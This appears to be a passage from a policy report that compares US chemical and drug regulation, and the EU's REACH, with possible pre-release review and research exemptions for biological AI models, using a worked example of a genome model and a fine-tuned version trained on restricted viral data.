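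Drug makers face the opposite incentive. They routinely screen for mutations and usually drop compounds that test positive. In the study that Creager cites, 7 percent of marketed drugs tested positive, compared with 20 percent of commercial chemicals, and the study attributes the difference to early screening. Drugs and industrial chemicals differ in other ways too, but this is good evidence that the burden of proof affects which products companies develop.

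In 1979 the EPA proposed rejecting notices that lacked required information. A Dow Chemical executive told Congress that the Act did not require manufacturers to perform particular tests, and he was largely right. By 1982 the agency had given up on standardizing the data and called its test methods informal guidelines.

Even so, by 2005 the EPA's reviews had led to action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11 percent. Companies withdrew over 1,600 notices, sometimes after the agency said it planned to impose controls, and the EPA issued orders on over 1,200 chemicals. The agency could therefore act on predictions even when a company had supplied no tests. However, some companies withdrew because they doubted that sales would cover the cost of testing, which suggests that Shaffer's warning was partly right. Some of those chemicals may have been harmless and useful.

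### The European contrast

REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, removes the advantage a company can gain from not knowing a chemical's risks. Article 5, *No data, no market* (2014 version, UK legislation website), bars companies from making or selling a substance that requires registration until they have registered it. The duty to register starts at one tonne a year, according to *Registration*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA). The company must assess the hazards itself and submit a standard set of data, which depends on the tonnage.

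Under registration, a company that has no data may not sell its product. Registration differs from drug approval because the company's basic duty is to produce and submit the evidence, not to persuade an official that the benefits exceed the risks. A legislature can require evidence from every developer without making an agency approve every product.

In 1993 the EPA and the EU checked the EPA's predictions against test results that companies had filed under an earlier European system. The EPA's methods were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment but poor at identifying those that break down quickly. An agency that relies on prediction needs somebody to keep running real tests, but the American law gave companies little reason to run them.

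### Existing chemicals and new uses

The Act defined a new chemical as one not on the EPA's inventory. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when reviews began in 1979, and the EPA added them to the inventory without review. Any company could make a listed chemical without filing a notice.

The EPA could still order tests of these chemicals, but it first had to find a possible risk or substantial production and exposure. This was often circular, because the agency needed evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide it. By 2005 it had required tests of fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals and had reviewed about 2 percent of them internally.

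Removing a listed chemical from sale was even harder. The EPA restricted many uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned parts of the rule two years later. The court held that the agency had to weigh the costs of its actions when deciding which risks were unreasonable, as Yen and Bowers (2021) explain in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. Because asbestos was a known human carcinogen, the ruling was a discouraging precedent for regulating chemicals with weaker evidence of harm.

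The EPA judged each new chemical by the company's own estimates of volume and use, but the company did not have to keep to those estimates after the review. It could describe a solvent as meant for sealed factory equipment, wait out the 90-day review, and later sell it in a household cleaner without telling the EPA.

The Act's remedy is the significant new use rule. The EPA can designate a use of a chemical as a significant new use after considering how much companies would make, how they would make and dispose of it, and whether the use would change the type, amount or duration of exposure. Anyone who wants to make or process the chemical for that use must file a new notice and wait at least 90 days. In 2003, for example, the EPA required a notice for any use of one benzenesulfonic acid salt beyond those in the salt's original notice.

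This power is useful because it applies to every company that handles the chemical, including those that had no part in the first review. But the agency has to write the rule first. By 2005 the EPA had required such notices for about 570 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had received, or less than 2 percent.

### A notice for the example model

Creager and GAO do not discuss AI, so applying the chemicals law to biological models is an extrapolation, and the details below are worked illustrations. The university group's notice for the example model might contain:

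- **Identity:** a genome model with 7 billion parameters, its architecture, and a digital fingerprint that identifies this exact set of weights.
- **Training data:** 2 trillion nucleotides from named public databases, and the filter that the group used to leave out viruses that infect humans.
- **Compute:** 8.4 × 10^22 operations.
- **Intended uses:** predicting the effects of mutations in bacteria and crop plants.
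- **Intended access:** a paper, the code and open weights, with an expected 5,000 downloads in the first year.
- **Tests already run:** accuracy at predicting the effects of known mutations. The group has run no tests for capabilities of concern.

The group could write this notice from its own records, which is an advantage over a drug-style application. An agency that received such notices would also know who was building which models, which nobody knows now. But under the 1976 rules, the agency would have to identify a possible risk from the first five entries alone. If it could not, the group would post the weights after 90 days.

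Suppose a doctoral student in the group wants to test whether fine-tuning on viral data would restore the abilities that the filter was meant to prevent. A reviewer would need to know this. But the group can submit a complete notice without the experiment, and if the student runs it and the abilities return, the group must report the result and may have to delay or abandon the release. This incentive not to test would probably be weaker in a university than in a chemical company, because academics can get credit for publishing a worrying result, but a law still should not reward a developer for leaving its model untested.

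A short list of compulsory tests would fix most of this, as the European regulation, REACH, does for chemicals. REACH adjusts its data requirements to tonnage, a rough guide to how many people will be exposed to a substance. Adjusting tests to the number of users would not work for a biological model, since one download by the wrong person may be enough to cause harm. The agency could instead adjust the tests to how sensitive the training data is.

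The 1976 Act also let the EPA list chemicals that may present an unreasonable risk. Anyone filing a notice for a listed chemical had to submit data that they believed showed it would not present such a risk. This approach would suit biological models well. An agency could list models trained on data that link the genomes of human viruses to their transmissibility. Developers of those models would have to provide evidence of safety, while the university group would only have to file a notice and run the short list of tests.

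The law would also have to specify when the notice is due. A chemical company can make a small research batch, test it, and file before full-scale production. A model has no such middle stage, because training is expensive and copying the trained model costs almost nothing. A notice before training could describe only plans, but a notice before release would miss models that a company trains for its own use. Requiring a brief, easily prepared notice before training and a fuller one before release would address both problems.

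### What similar models could predict

An agency could screen a new model by predicting its abilities from those of tested models with similar architecture, size and training data. A model trained only on plant genomes, and no larger than ten others that had passed their tests, would probably not need a month of work by expert evaluators.

The method would be least reliable for models trained on sensitive data, where it matters most. The university's original model is, by most measures, the closest match to the company's fine-tuned version. The two have the same architecture and size, and their training compute differs by 0.5 percent. A reviewer who relied on these features would predict that the company's version was as safe as the original, even though the restricted viral data are the reason to worry about it. Rivera's comparison of AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion showed that compute is also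 a poor guide across different designs. Training data should therefore count for more than size, and a model trained on sensitive data that no tested model has used should go straight to full testing.

An agency reviewing biological AI models would also need test results from many models to compare new ones against. The EPA had test results for many chemicals, though it wanted more. If few developers test for capabilities of concern, the new agency would start with almost no results, and its early predictions would be little better than expert guesses.

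Even a fairly good screen would let some dangerous models through. Suppose developers file 1,000 notices and 10 of the models have a capability of concern. A screen flags 8 of those 10, along with 198 (20 percent) of the 990 harmless models. The agency then has to test 206 models in full instead of 1,000, but it clears two dangerous ones. Although the agency could later restrict production of a chemical it had cleared by mistake, it could not do the same with open weights. It can use prediction to decide which models need less testing, but prediction should not replace the short list of compulsory tests for a model whose weights will be open.

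### Models already released

An inventory of existing biological models would be long from the start, since Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 tools. Some exemption for models with open weights is unavoidable because an agency cannot recall the copies, but it could still test the most capable ones. Reviewers could use the results to see which abilities are already public, so that they do not hold back a new model for something anyone can already download. The results would also provide the comparisons needed for prediction.

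The case for exempting a model is much weaker when its developer offers it only through an access service, because the developer still controls it and can add safeguards or withdraw it. A law that put every existing model on a permanent safe list would give up this control without any benefit and repeat the mistake Congress made with the original 62,000 chemicals.

The Act's notice requirement began 30 days after the EPA first published the inventory. The EPA published it in June 1979, almost three years after Ford signed the law. A similar delay would be long for biological AI, and it would give developers a reason to rush models out before the deadline. Congress could prevent this by exempting only models released before the bill was introduced.

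### When a modified model needs a new notice

TSCA defines a chemical by its molecular identity, so a company that adds one atom to a molecule has made a different chemical. If a law defined models the same way, changing a single parameter would create a new model. A laboratory that spent an afternoon fine-tuning the example model on soil bacteria would have to file a notice and wait 90 days. But under a definition based on the model's name or architecture, the company's version with viral data would count as the university's model and need no notice.

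A better approach would combine the two parts of the chemicals law. Further training would make a new model once it exceeded a set share of the original compute, such as 10 percent. Below that level, a fresh notice would be due only for a significant new use, which the agency would define by the kind of data added or the form of access. For the example model, the results would be:

| Change | Extra compute | Notice required |
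|---|---|---|
| A laboratory fine-tunes it on 1 billion nucleotides from soil bacteria | 0.05% | None |
| A company fine-tunes it on 10 billion nucleotides of restricted viral data | 0.5% | Significant new use |
| A developer trains it on 400 billion more nucleotides from plants | 20% | New model |
| A developer that has offered it only through an access service posts the weights | None | Significant new use |

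The 10 percent figure is arbitrary, and an agency would have to adjust it with experience. The agency would also have to add up successive rounds of training, or a developer could stay below the limit by training in small steps. The data rule matters more because it is the only one that applies to the company's version. If the rule followed TSCA, it would bind the company even though the university filed the original notice, and even if the company never released its version.

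The agency should write these rules once for all biological models. The EPA wrote its rules for individual chemicals, and they covered less than 2 percent of the new ones. An agency that wrote rules for individual models would quickly fall behind, because anyone with a model's weights can produce another version in days.

Compliance is a harder problem. Inspectors can find a chemical plant because it has a site, workers and suppliers, but the company's fine-tuning could be done on a single processor. It needs about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, which a processor running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 12 days. A company with customers and lawyers would probably file the notice, but someone who wanted to make a weapon would not, and the agency would have no practical way of knowing.

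## Exemptions for research and small quantities

Drug and chemical regulators need evidence that only experiments can supply, so they let scientists work with products not yet reviewed for sale. Each exemption carries a condition that limits risk, usually by restricting how much of the product exists or who comes into contact with it. Biological AI models need a research exemption for the same reason, but the usual conditions do not limit the risk from a file that anyone can copy.

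### Trials of unapproved drugs

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people files an investigational new drug application (IND), formerly and more descriptively called a notice of claimed investigational exemption. *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), allows a company with an IND in effect to ship the drug for clinical trials without the approval it would need to sell it. A drug meant only for use in test tubes or laboratory animals needs no IND if the supplier follows the shipping rules.

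Trials may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug in a clinical investigation* (2011). Drug approval has the opposite default, since a drug stays off the market if the FDA does nothing. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the agency can impose a hold if a trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. The company must then answer the objections and wait for the agency to lift the hold. Reviewers have only a month to notice missing evidence before the first volunteers may receive the drug, although the agency can still suspend the trial after that.

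The FDA accepts this quick review because other conditions protect trial participants. Investigators must obtain informed consent and have an ethics board review the study. The company may ship the drug only to investigators named in the application (FindLaw's copy of the same regulation, 2025). The package must carry a warning that federal law limits the drug to investigational use. The company may not sell or test-market the drug, and it needs written permission to charge patients even for its direct costs. Such limits are meant to prevent abuses like Merrell's distribution of thalidomide.

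The number of people exposed also grows as evidence accumulates. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, Phase 2 no more than several hundred, and Phase 3 up to several thousand. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, which explains the 1987 rules, the FDA said it had narrowed Phase 1 review to the safety of the subjects to remove obstacles to innovation. It accepted that a few badly designed studies would go ahead as a result, which was sensible for a trial of 50 volunteers under close observation.

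### Research, test marketing and low volumes under TSCA

TSCA exempts new chemicals that a company makes only in small quantities and solely for research. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024) adds two conditions. The company must warn everyone who works with the chemical of any health risk it has reason to suspect, and a technically qualified person must use the chemical or supervise its use. A laboratory does not have to check its files for signs of danger if it handles the chemical with the care due to a substance of unknown toxicity and passes it only to similar laboratories.

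The exemption sets no limit in kilograms and requires no application. The EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* places the full burden of proving eligibility on the company that claims the exemption. A company may sell the chemical to other researchers with a written notice that it is for research only, but may not distribute it to consumers. The EPA often will not know that an exempt chemical exists. It is even less likely to know about chemicals made in most university work, because the premanufacture rules exclude those made solely for non-commercial research.

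A company that wants to try a chemical with customers can apply for a test-marketing exemption. It must show that the test will not present an unreasonable risk, so here the company bears the burden of proof, as it does in drug approval. The EPA has 45 days to decide. A separate low-volume exemption covers chemicals made in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less a year, and its review takes 30 days instead of the usual 90.

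These exemptions account for a large share of the EPA's work on new chemicals. By 2021 the agency had received over 14,000 exemption applications and more than 40,000 premanufacture notices, according to Yen and Bowers. These figures exclude research chemicals, which require no application. The exemptions in a law on biological AI models will probably matter as much as its main rule.

### Engineered microorganisms

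TSCA's definition of a chemical substance is broad enough to include living microorganisms. A small quantity of these offers little assurance of safety because, unlike a solvent, they may multiply. A 1986 federal policy document, posted by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), noted that some engineered microorganisms may be able to "reproduce, proliferate, and become established" in the environment.

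The EPA dealt with this in 1997, in *Microbial Products of Biotechnology; Final Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. The rule applies to microorganisms that combine genetic material from different genera, the biological groups one level above species. It provides three main routes, described in detail in the eCFR's *Reporting Requirements and Review Processes for Microorganisms* (1997):

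- **Commercial activity notice.** A company files this at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new microorganism for general commercial use. It must wait for the EPA to make a finding on risk.
- **Experimental release application.** A researcher who wants to test a microorganism outdoors files this at least 60 days beforehand. The test may not begin without the EPA's written approval, even if the 60 days run out.
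- **Contained research.** A researcher who keeps the microorganism inside a structure, meaning a building or vessel designed to stop it from escaping, does not have to notify the EPA.

To create the third route, the EPA had to define "small quantities" for organisms that multiply. Under its definition, any amount counts as small if the work is solely for research, a technically qualified person supervises it, nobody intentionally tests the organism outside the structure, and the laboratory uses suitable controls to contain or kill it. A second official at the institution must approve those controls before the experiment starts. The laboratory must keep records, which the EPA can request, and the EPA can order changes. Researchers whose federal funding binds them to the safety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) are also exempt from these duties.

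The EPA reviews outdoor tests much more closely. The application has to describe the site, how near people live, how many organisms the researcher will release, and how the researcher would end the test in an emergency. The EPA must refuse unless it determines that the test will not present an unreasonable risk. It can also revoke an approval if serious new questions arise, and the researcher then has 48 hours to stop. The EPA made an exception for two well-understood soil bacteria, *Bradyrhizobium japonicum* and *Rhizobium meliloti*. Researchers can test strains with certain limited genetic changes on up to 10 acres after sending in a signed certificate.

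These rules apply to university scientists only if their research has a commercial purpose. The EPA counts research as commercial if a company pays for any part of it or if the researchers intend to gain a commercial advantage. A patent application for a commercial use is one sign of that intention.

### Why a small quantity means little for a model file

None of these rules covers AI models, so applying them to one is an extrapolation. The quantity of a chemical matters because people divide it up and consume it. A company that sells 10,000 kilograms of a new solvent to 5,000 customers supplies an average of two kilograms each. A single academic release of a model, however, can supply everyone who will ever want it, because each person who downloads it gets the whole model and the university keeps its own copy. At two bytes per parameter, the example model is a 14-gigabyte file, which takes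 about 19 minutes to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

The limits on drug trials do not carry over easily either. Volunteers in a Phase 1 trial accept a risk to themselves, but a person who misuses a biological model endangers others who have not agreed to it. Restricting a model to 80 users therefore does not keep the risk small if one of them wants to start an epidemic.

If Congress copied TSCA's research exemption, both versions of the example model would escape review. The university's model would be non-commercial academic research, and the group could post the weights with a notice that they are for research only. The company's version, fine-tuned on restricted viral data, would also be exempt as long as the company used it only for its own research, told its staff about known risks and put a qualified scientist in charge. Copying the low-volume exemption would have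 the same result, since a developer makes a model only once.

The rules on microorganisms are a much better starting point, because the EPA wrote them for things that copy themselves. Secure servers are the equivalent of a sealed building. While the weights stay there, the developer can count the users, record what they do and shut the model down. Posting the weights is like releasing bacteria into a field, except that no emergency plan can end the release. Under a similar rule, the company could continue its in-house work if it documented its security, and the university would need approval before posting the weights.

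A model is harder to contain than a microbe, however. A laboratory can kill its bacteria at the end of an experiment, but a dangerous sequence designed by a model is text that a scientist could email or publish in a paper. Thieves could also copy the weights without the developer noticing. The rule would need to cover dangerous outputs as well as the weights.

Test marketing may be easier to adapt. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers could offer the model to 50 vetted users, study their requests, and then admit several hundred more, much as drug trials expand from phase to phase. The FDA bans test marketing of unapproved drugs, but a hosted model is easier to withdraw than a drug that patients have already taken. TSCA's 45-day review, with the burden of proof on the developer, would suit such a trial.

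### Four possible substitutes for quantity

Since counting copies does not work, a law would need another way to identify research that can safely go ahead without review. Four candidates are the amount of compute, the sensitivity of the training data, a restriction to named users, and publication of a paper without the weights. They give different results for the example model:

| Condition for the exemption | The university's example model | The company's fine-tuned version |
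|---|---|---|
| Training used less than 10^23 operations | Exempt | Exempt |
| No sensitive training data | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Only named users have access | Exempt only if the group drops its plan to post the weights | Exempt while only company scientists use it |
| The developer publishes a paper but no weights | Exempt only if the group drops its plan to post the weights | Exempt |

Compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows the approximate figure before training begins, but it doesn't indicate how many people will have the model. A limit of 10^23 operations exempts both the original model and the company's version. A limit low enough to catch the company's short fine-tuning run would still miss the protein-design model RFdiffusion, which took about half as much compute as that run. It would also cover many models that nobody worries about.

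In *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*, Hopkins (2025), a lawyer at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, advises legislators to put compute figures in regulations rather than in statutes, which are slow to change. This is good advice for any numerical exemption.

Of the four conditions, only the sensitivity of the training data separates the two versions correctly. It also matches the reason for concern, which is what the company's version learned from the restricted data. But the condition covers only training that has already happened. The university's model would be exempt, the group could post the weights, and anyone with suitable data could then produce a version like the company's.

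This condition therefore depends on who can get the data. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the US government develop best practices for sharing large new datasets on dangerous traits of pathogens, and suggest the NIH's policies on certain human genomic data as a template. An agency could build on this by attaching the research exemption to the data, so that a laboratory receiving the restricted viral data would sign an agreement to keep any model trained on them on its own servers. The rule would cover small teams that inspectors would not otherwise find, but not a team that collected its own data or stole someone else's.

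A restriction to named users is close to the rule that a drug company may ship an unapproved drug only to named investigators. It would let the university share its weights with laboratories that want to check the results or adapt the model. Here a small number does help, because every extra copy is another chance of a leak. Suppose that each laboratory has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others. With 5 laboratories, the chance of at least one leak is

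1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9 percent.

If each laboratory with a copy of the model has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among 20 laboratories is about 18 percent that year. A leak is permanent, so the risk adds up over the years. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but the calculation suggests that an exemption for named users should either set a low limit on their number or require them to run the model on the developer's servers.

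The last option is to publish a paper but withhold the weights. The drug rules similarly forbid a company to promote or sell an investigational drug but do not restrict the full exchange of scientific information about it. Without the weights, a reader who wanted the example model would have to train it from scratch. This would take more than six years on the processor that could complete the company's fine-tuning in 12 days. With 100 such processors it would take about 24 days, so withholding the weights would stop an amateur but not a well-funded laboratory.

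A paper about the company's version would offer less protection if the university had already posted its weights. A reader with similar data could repeat the work in only those 12 days on one processor. In both cases other scientists would be unable to test the model themselves, which was the complaint about AlphaFold 3.

None of the four is enough alone, but data and access work well together. The sensitivity of the data is a reasonable guide to how much oversight the research needs. Whether the work counts as contained depends on who can obtain the weights.

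### Should academic work be exempt?

Universities have a strong claim to lighter treatment. Bloomfield and colleagues want policy to preserve broad autonomy for researchers to develop models, publish and collaborate, and they note that scientific openness also benefits public health. They chose narrow triggers based on compute and data partly to avoid hampering academic freedom. Delay is a particular problem for small groups. If the twelve people behind the example model had to wait 90 days before each experiment, a doctoral student could test only a few ideas a year, even though much of that work would never be released.

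TSCA can exempt academic chemistry because the chemicals mostly stay in the laboratory. Much of the work on biological AI models is academic too, but academics are the developers most likely to give their models away. Bloomfield and colleagues describe publishing the weights as the current norm in academia. An exemption for universities would therefore exclude many of the releases that a law on pre-release evaluation is meant to cover.

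Bloomfield and colleagues think industry will likely build more of the leading models, because the computing power needed is growing exponentially. An academic exemption would then cover fewer of the largest models, but it would still cover specialized ones like the company's version of the example model, which any university department could afford to train.

A test of commercial purpose would not help either. Under the microorganism rules, a grant from a seed company could bring the university's project under review, while the same project with public money might be outside TSCA, even though the model's weights would be identical. Bloomfield and colleagues are right that a duty to evaluate models should not depend on who funds them.

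A law could resolve much of this disagreement by exempting research but reviewing the release of model weights. The case for academic freedom is strongest for training models, studying them and publishing findings, while the case against an exemption is almost entirely about releasing the weights. Some academics would object that sharing the model is part of publishing, because others cannot fully check a result without the weights. That concern is reasonable, but sharing the weights with named laboratories would meet most of the need.

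### A research exemption for biological models

The exemption should begin with contained work. Any developer, academic or commercial, could train and study a model on its own secure servers without waiting for approval. The developer would name a person responsible for security, have a second official at the institution approve the security arrangements, and keep a record of who used the model. The agency could request these records, as the EPA can for contained microorganisms. The developer would still file the brief notice before training, but this would not delay the work.

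Tests for capabilities of concern should be exempt on the same terms. Hopkins explains that testing a biological model carries its own risks. A chatbot under test usually repeats existing information, but a biological model may produce something new and dangerous, and laboratory work to confirm the result could cause an accident. One model's output may become harmful only after a second model has improved it, so evaluators may have to test several together. A developer that needed a permit for every such experiment would have another reason not to test for these capabilities. But the computer work and the laboratory work need separate safeguards, and exempting the first should not override existing biosafety rules for the second.

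Models trained on sensitive data call for stricter treatment. A company that fine-tunes a university's model weights on restricted viral data should still file a significant new use notice, even if it plans to keep the resulting model to itself, because outsiders could steal the model and employees could misuse it. The agency could let the work continue during the review if security was adequate, and order changes if it was not.

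The next step is to share the weights with named outsiders. For a model trained on ordinary data, the 30-day rule for drug trials would work well. The university would submit a list of laboratories and the terms they had accepted, and could send the weights after 30 days unless the agency objected. For a model trained on sensitive data, the university should need the agency's written approval, as with the outdoor release of a microorganism, because allowing release when the agency misses a deadline is tolerable only if a mistake would be limited or reversible.

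Open release would fall outside the research exemption for any developer, so the university would file its full notice and run the short list of compulsory tests before posting the example model. To spare low-risk work, the agency could publish a list of exempt types of model, as the EPA did for the two soil bacteria. The list might include models trained only on plant genomes, but the example model would not qualify because its training data include many other organisms.

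Hopkins suggests that it may be appropriate to assess a biological model's risks before development, and that a developer who has done so might not need another evaluation before deployment. This is reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where its use can still be restricted if unexpected problems appear, but it is too lenient for open weights. An early assessment of the example model would have recorded public data, a filter for human viruses and a harmless purpose. It could not have measured how much of the missing ability a user might restore by fine-tuning, because the model did not exist yet.

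## Review deadlines and backlogs, 1992 to 2026

From 1962, companies needed FDA approval before they could sell a new drug, and they complained that the agency was slow. Reviews took an average of 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. To speed them up, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The agency used the fees to hire more reviewers, and in return it accepted target dates for its decisions.

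The FDA's target for reviewing a standard application was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008). The target is six months for priority drugs, which promise a major improvement on existing treatments. The agency committed to meeting these targets for 90 percent of applications. The average review had fallen to 19 months by 2001, but it was still longer than the target, partly because a decision can be a request for more evidence, which starts another round of review. In 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

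The 1992 law did not change the default rule, so a drug still has to wait if the FDA misses a target. No law requires the agency to meet the targets, but officials have a strong reason to try because Congress has to renew the fees every five years.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Reviewers under pressure to meet a deadline might approve drugs they would otherwise have studied for longer. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested this by comparing drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They looked for later problems such as safety withdrawals and new "black box" warnings, the most serious warnings the FDA puts on a label. Many approvals came shortly before the deadline, and about 14 percent of those drugs later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the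 others.

The FDA challenged Carpenter's data and pointed out mistakes. Carpenter admitted his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but he said the FDA's own records had missed many too. He published the raw data with a 151-page memo. In the corrected figures for approvals from 1993 to 2005, severe problems affected 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others.

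An odds ratio is a common way to compare two such groups. The odds of a problem are the share of drugs with one divided by the share without, so the corrected figures give

(0.15 ÷ 0.85) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 3.4.

The same calculation on the original figures gives 5.3. Both ratios are rough because they use rounded percentages and don't adjust for differences between the drugs. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 7.9 for the corrected ratio. The correction therefore weakened the result a good deal but did not remove it.

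Drugs approved near the deadline could have more safety problems later even if nobody hurried, because reviewers can approve easy cases early and may be left with drugs whose evidence is more doubtful. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli raised a similar objection to a 2012 follow-up study by Carpenter and other colleagues. They found errors in its data and said that it omitted obvious confounding variables. After correcting both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so the critics were defending their own agency, but their objection is fair.

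The evidence that deadlines made drugs less safe is suggestive at best. It is easier to establish that approvals bunched around deadlines, since this requires only comparing dates, and the bunching alone justifies designing deadlines carefully. An agency that reviews biological models could let evaluators extend a review for a stated reason, such as an unexplained test result, without counting the extension as a failure.

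### The 2016 amendments to TSCA

The deadline in the original chemicals law favored companies, often most of all when little was known about their chemicals. Doa (2025) testified to a House subcommittee that many chemicals with little data and few close analogs reached the market without restrictions.

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016 ended release by silence. The EPA must now make one of five findings before the company may start production. The agency explains them in the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*:

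| Finding | What the EPA does | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Publishes the finding, sometimes with a significant new use rule | Start production |
| There is too little information to judge | Issues an order | Produce under restrictions, or run tests first |
| The chemical may present an unreasonable risk | Issues an order | Produce under restrictions, or run tests first |
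| Production or exposure will be substantial | Issues an order | Produce under restrictions |
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Issues an order or a rule | Produce under restrictions, or not at all |

The second finding shifts much of the burden of proof to the company. The agency can now issue an order solely because evidence is missing, which it could not do under the 1976 Act, so a company risks an order if it gives the agency too little evidence to judge.

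The EPA rarely refuses a chemical outright. By April 2025 it had made about 1,800 findings under the new law and had barred production in only 23 cases, either altogether or until the company supplied more information. A federal appeals court later threw out nine of those orders. Most companies that receive a decision can therefore sell their chemical in some form, and they mainly complain about the wait and the conditions.

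Congress now requires the EPA to make a risk determination on every notice, rather than on the roughly one in five it used to select, but did not extend the deadline. The agency describes this as a fivefold increase in its workload. That probably overstates the extra effort, since staff had always given every notice at least a first look, but the increase was certainly large.

### How the backlog grew

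On April 1, 2025, the EPA had 564 cases under review, including 427 notices and 137 exemption applications. On June 1, 2026, it had 571, down from 584 in January, according to a law firm's summary, Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026). The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, counted 453 new chemicals under review on May 28, 2026, in *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). The 90-day deadline had passed for 416 of them, or 92 percent, and 307 had been waiting for more than a year.

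Companies account for some of that delay. Of the 427 notices pending in April 2025, 136 were waiting for the company to send more information or sign an order, and the other 291 were waiting for the EPA. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, said in 2022 that 200 to 300 submissions had typically been awaiting agency action since the amendments. The 2025 figure is near the top of that range, so the part of the backlog that the EPA controls seems to have grown less than the total.

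Average review times now run to several years. The EPA completed 165 cases in fiscal 2024 and 135 in fiscal 2025, when it received 154 premanufacture notices. Bergeson & Campbell see a promising sign in 18 notices that the EPA both received and decided in fiscal 2025, with an average wait of under six months. That average is less informative than the totals because it excludes the year's slow cases, which are still in the queue, and any case received and decided within one fiscal year must take 12 months or less.

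The share of chemicals with restrictions also rose sharply, though the size of the rise depends on how one counts. *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (Engler, 2026) reports that the share of decided premanufacture notices with some kind of restriction was 22 percent in 2016, 88 percent in 2017, 81 percent in 2019 and 89 percent in 2025. Yet the EPA's statistics put 77 percent of its findings in fiscal 2019 in the category "allowed to commercialize without restrictions." The two counts cover slightly different years and types of notice, but they probably differ mainly because the EPA puts a chemical in that category even if it also writes a significant new use rule for it, while Engler counts such a rule as a restriction. The two measures are much closer in recent years. By the EPA's count, 78 percent of findings in fiscal 2024 led to an order.

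Companies now file far fewer premanufacture notices. Engler says the EPA usually received at least 600 a year before 2016, compared with 156 in fiscal 2025. Fewer chemicals also reach production. In fiscal 2017, the EPA received 289 notices that production had begun, compared with 124 in fiscal 2024. Some of this decline may have nothing to do with the law, but the queue keeps growing even though fewer notices arrive, which is a bad sign.

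### Two explanations for the delay

Richard Engler, who reviewed chemicals at the EPA for 17 years and is now director of chemistry at Bergeson & Campbell, testified to a Senate committee in March 2026 on behalf of an industry coalition. He blamed unclear wording in the statute, which requires the EPA to choose between "not likely to present" and "may present" an unreasonable risk and to consider "reasonably foreseen" uses. Engler says the agency restricts any chemical with more than a low hazard because somebody might someday use it in a way that exceeds a safety threshold.

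Engler's best example is a biodegradable laundry ingredient. The EPA found no risk in its worst-case models but was still concerned about fish. Engler's firm calculated that the known processing site would have to use seven times the chemical's annual production to exceed the threshold, which is more than the US detergent market could use. The EPA restricted the ingredient anyway. Engler says customers avoid restricted chemicals even when they could easily comply, because a missing record can bring a fine of nearly $50,000 a day.

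This reading of the law also discourages testing. If only a finding of low hazard frees a chemical from restrictions, a company with a moderately hazardous chemical cannot improve its position with good data on exposure or risk. Engler says that test results do not shorten the review either, and that companies therefore avoid the time and expense of testing. The amendments ended the advantage of not knowing a chemical's risks, but by his account they did not reward testing.

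Freedhoff emphasizes staffing and funding more. In *Submitted Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff*, from the same Senate hearing, Freedhoff (2026) says that she helped draft the amendments as a congressional aide. In 2022 she said that the first Trump administration had not asked for more money for new chemicals and had moved staff to reviews of existing ones. Freedhoff (2024) again told the committee that years of underfunding had delayed the work, but that a budget increase in 2023 had helped.

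Engler replies that the extra money made little difference, but his own table only partly supports this. The EPA decided 96 premanufacture notices in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 144 in 2024, a 50% increase in two years. It then decided only 89 in 2025, although its budget for chemical reviews had gone up again. The EPA's inspector general, quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026), says the agency has since moved some of its research staff to the chemicals office to help with the backlog.

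The role of missing data is also disputed. Witnesses at earlier hearings blamed poor submissions for much of the delay. Engler concedes that some are poor, but says that even notices with many toxicity studies sit in the queue. Late information does seem to be a real burden on the EPA. In the six months to March 2025, its staff completed 178 first risk assessments and reworked 80 because a company sent something new or a new question came up. The agency tightened its submission requirements in December 2024, so it should become clearer whether fuller notices move faster.

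The strongest evidence for Engler's view comes from fiscal 2019, when the EPA completed 402 reviews and cleared two-thirds of them without an order. In fiscal 2024, with a considerably larger budget, it completed 216. Orders take time to write and negotiate, and in April 2025, 81 cases were waiting only for a company's signature. The standard that reviewers apply clearly affects the length of the queue, but these figures don't show whether the faster decisions of 2019 were good ones.

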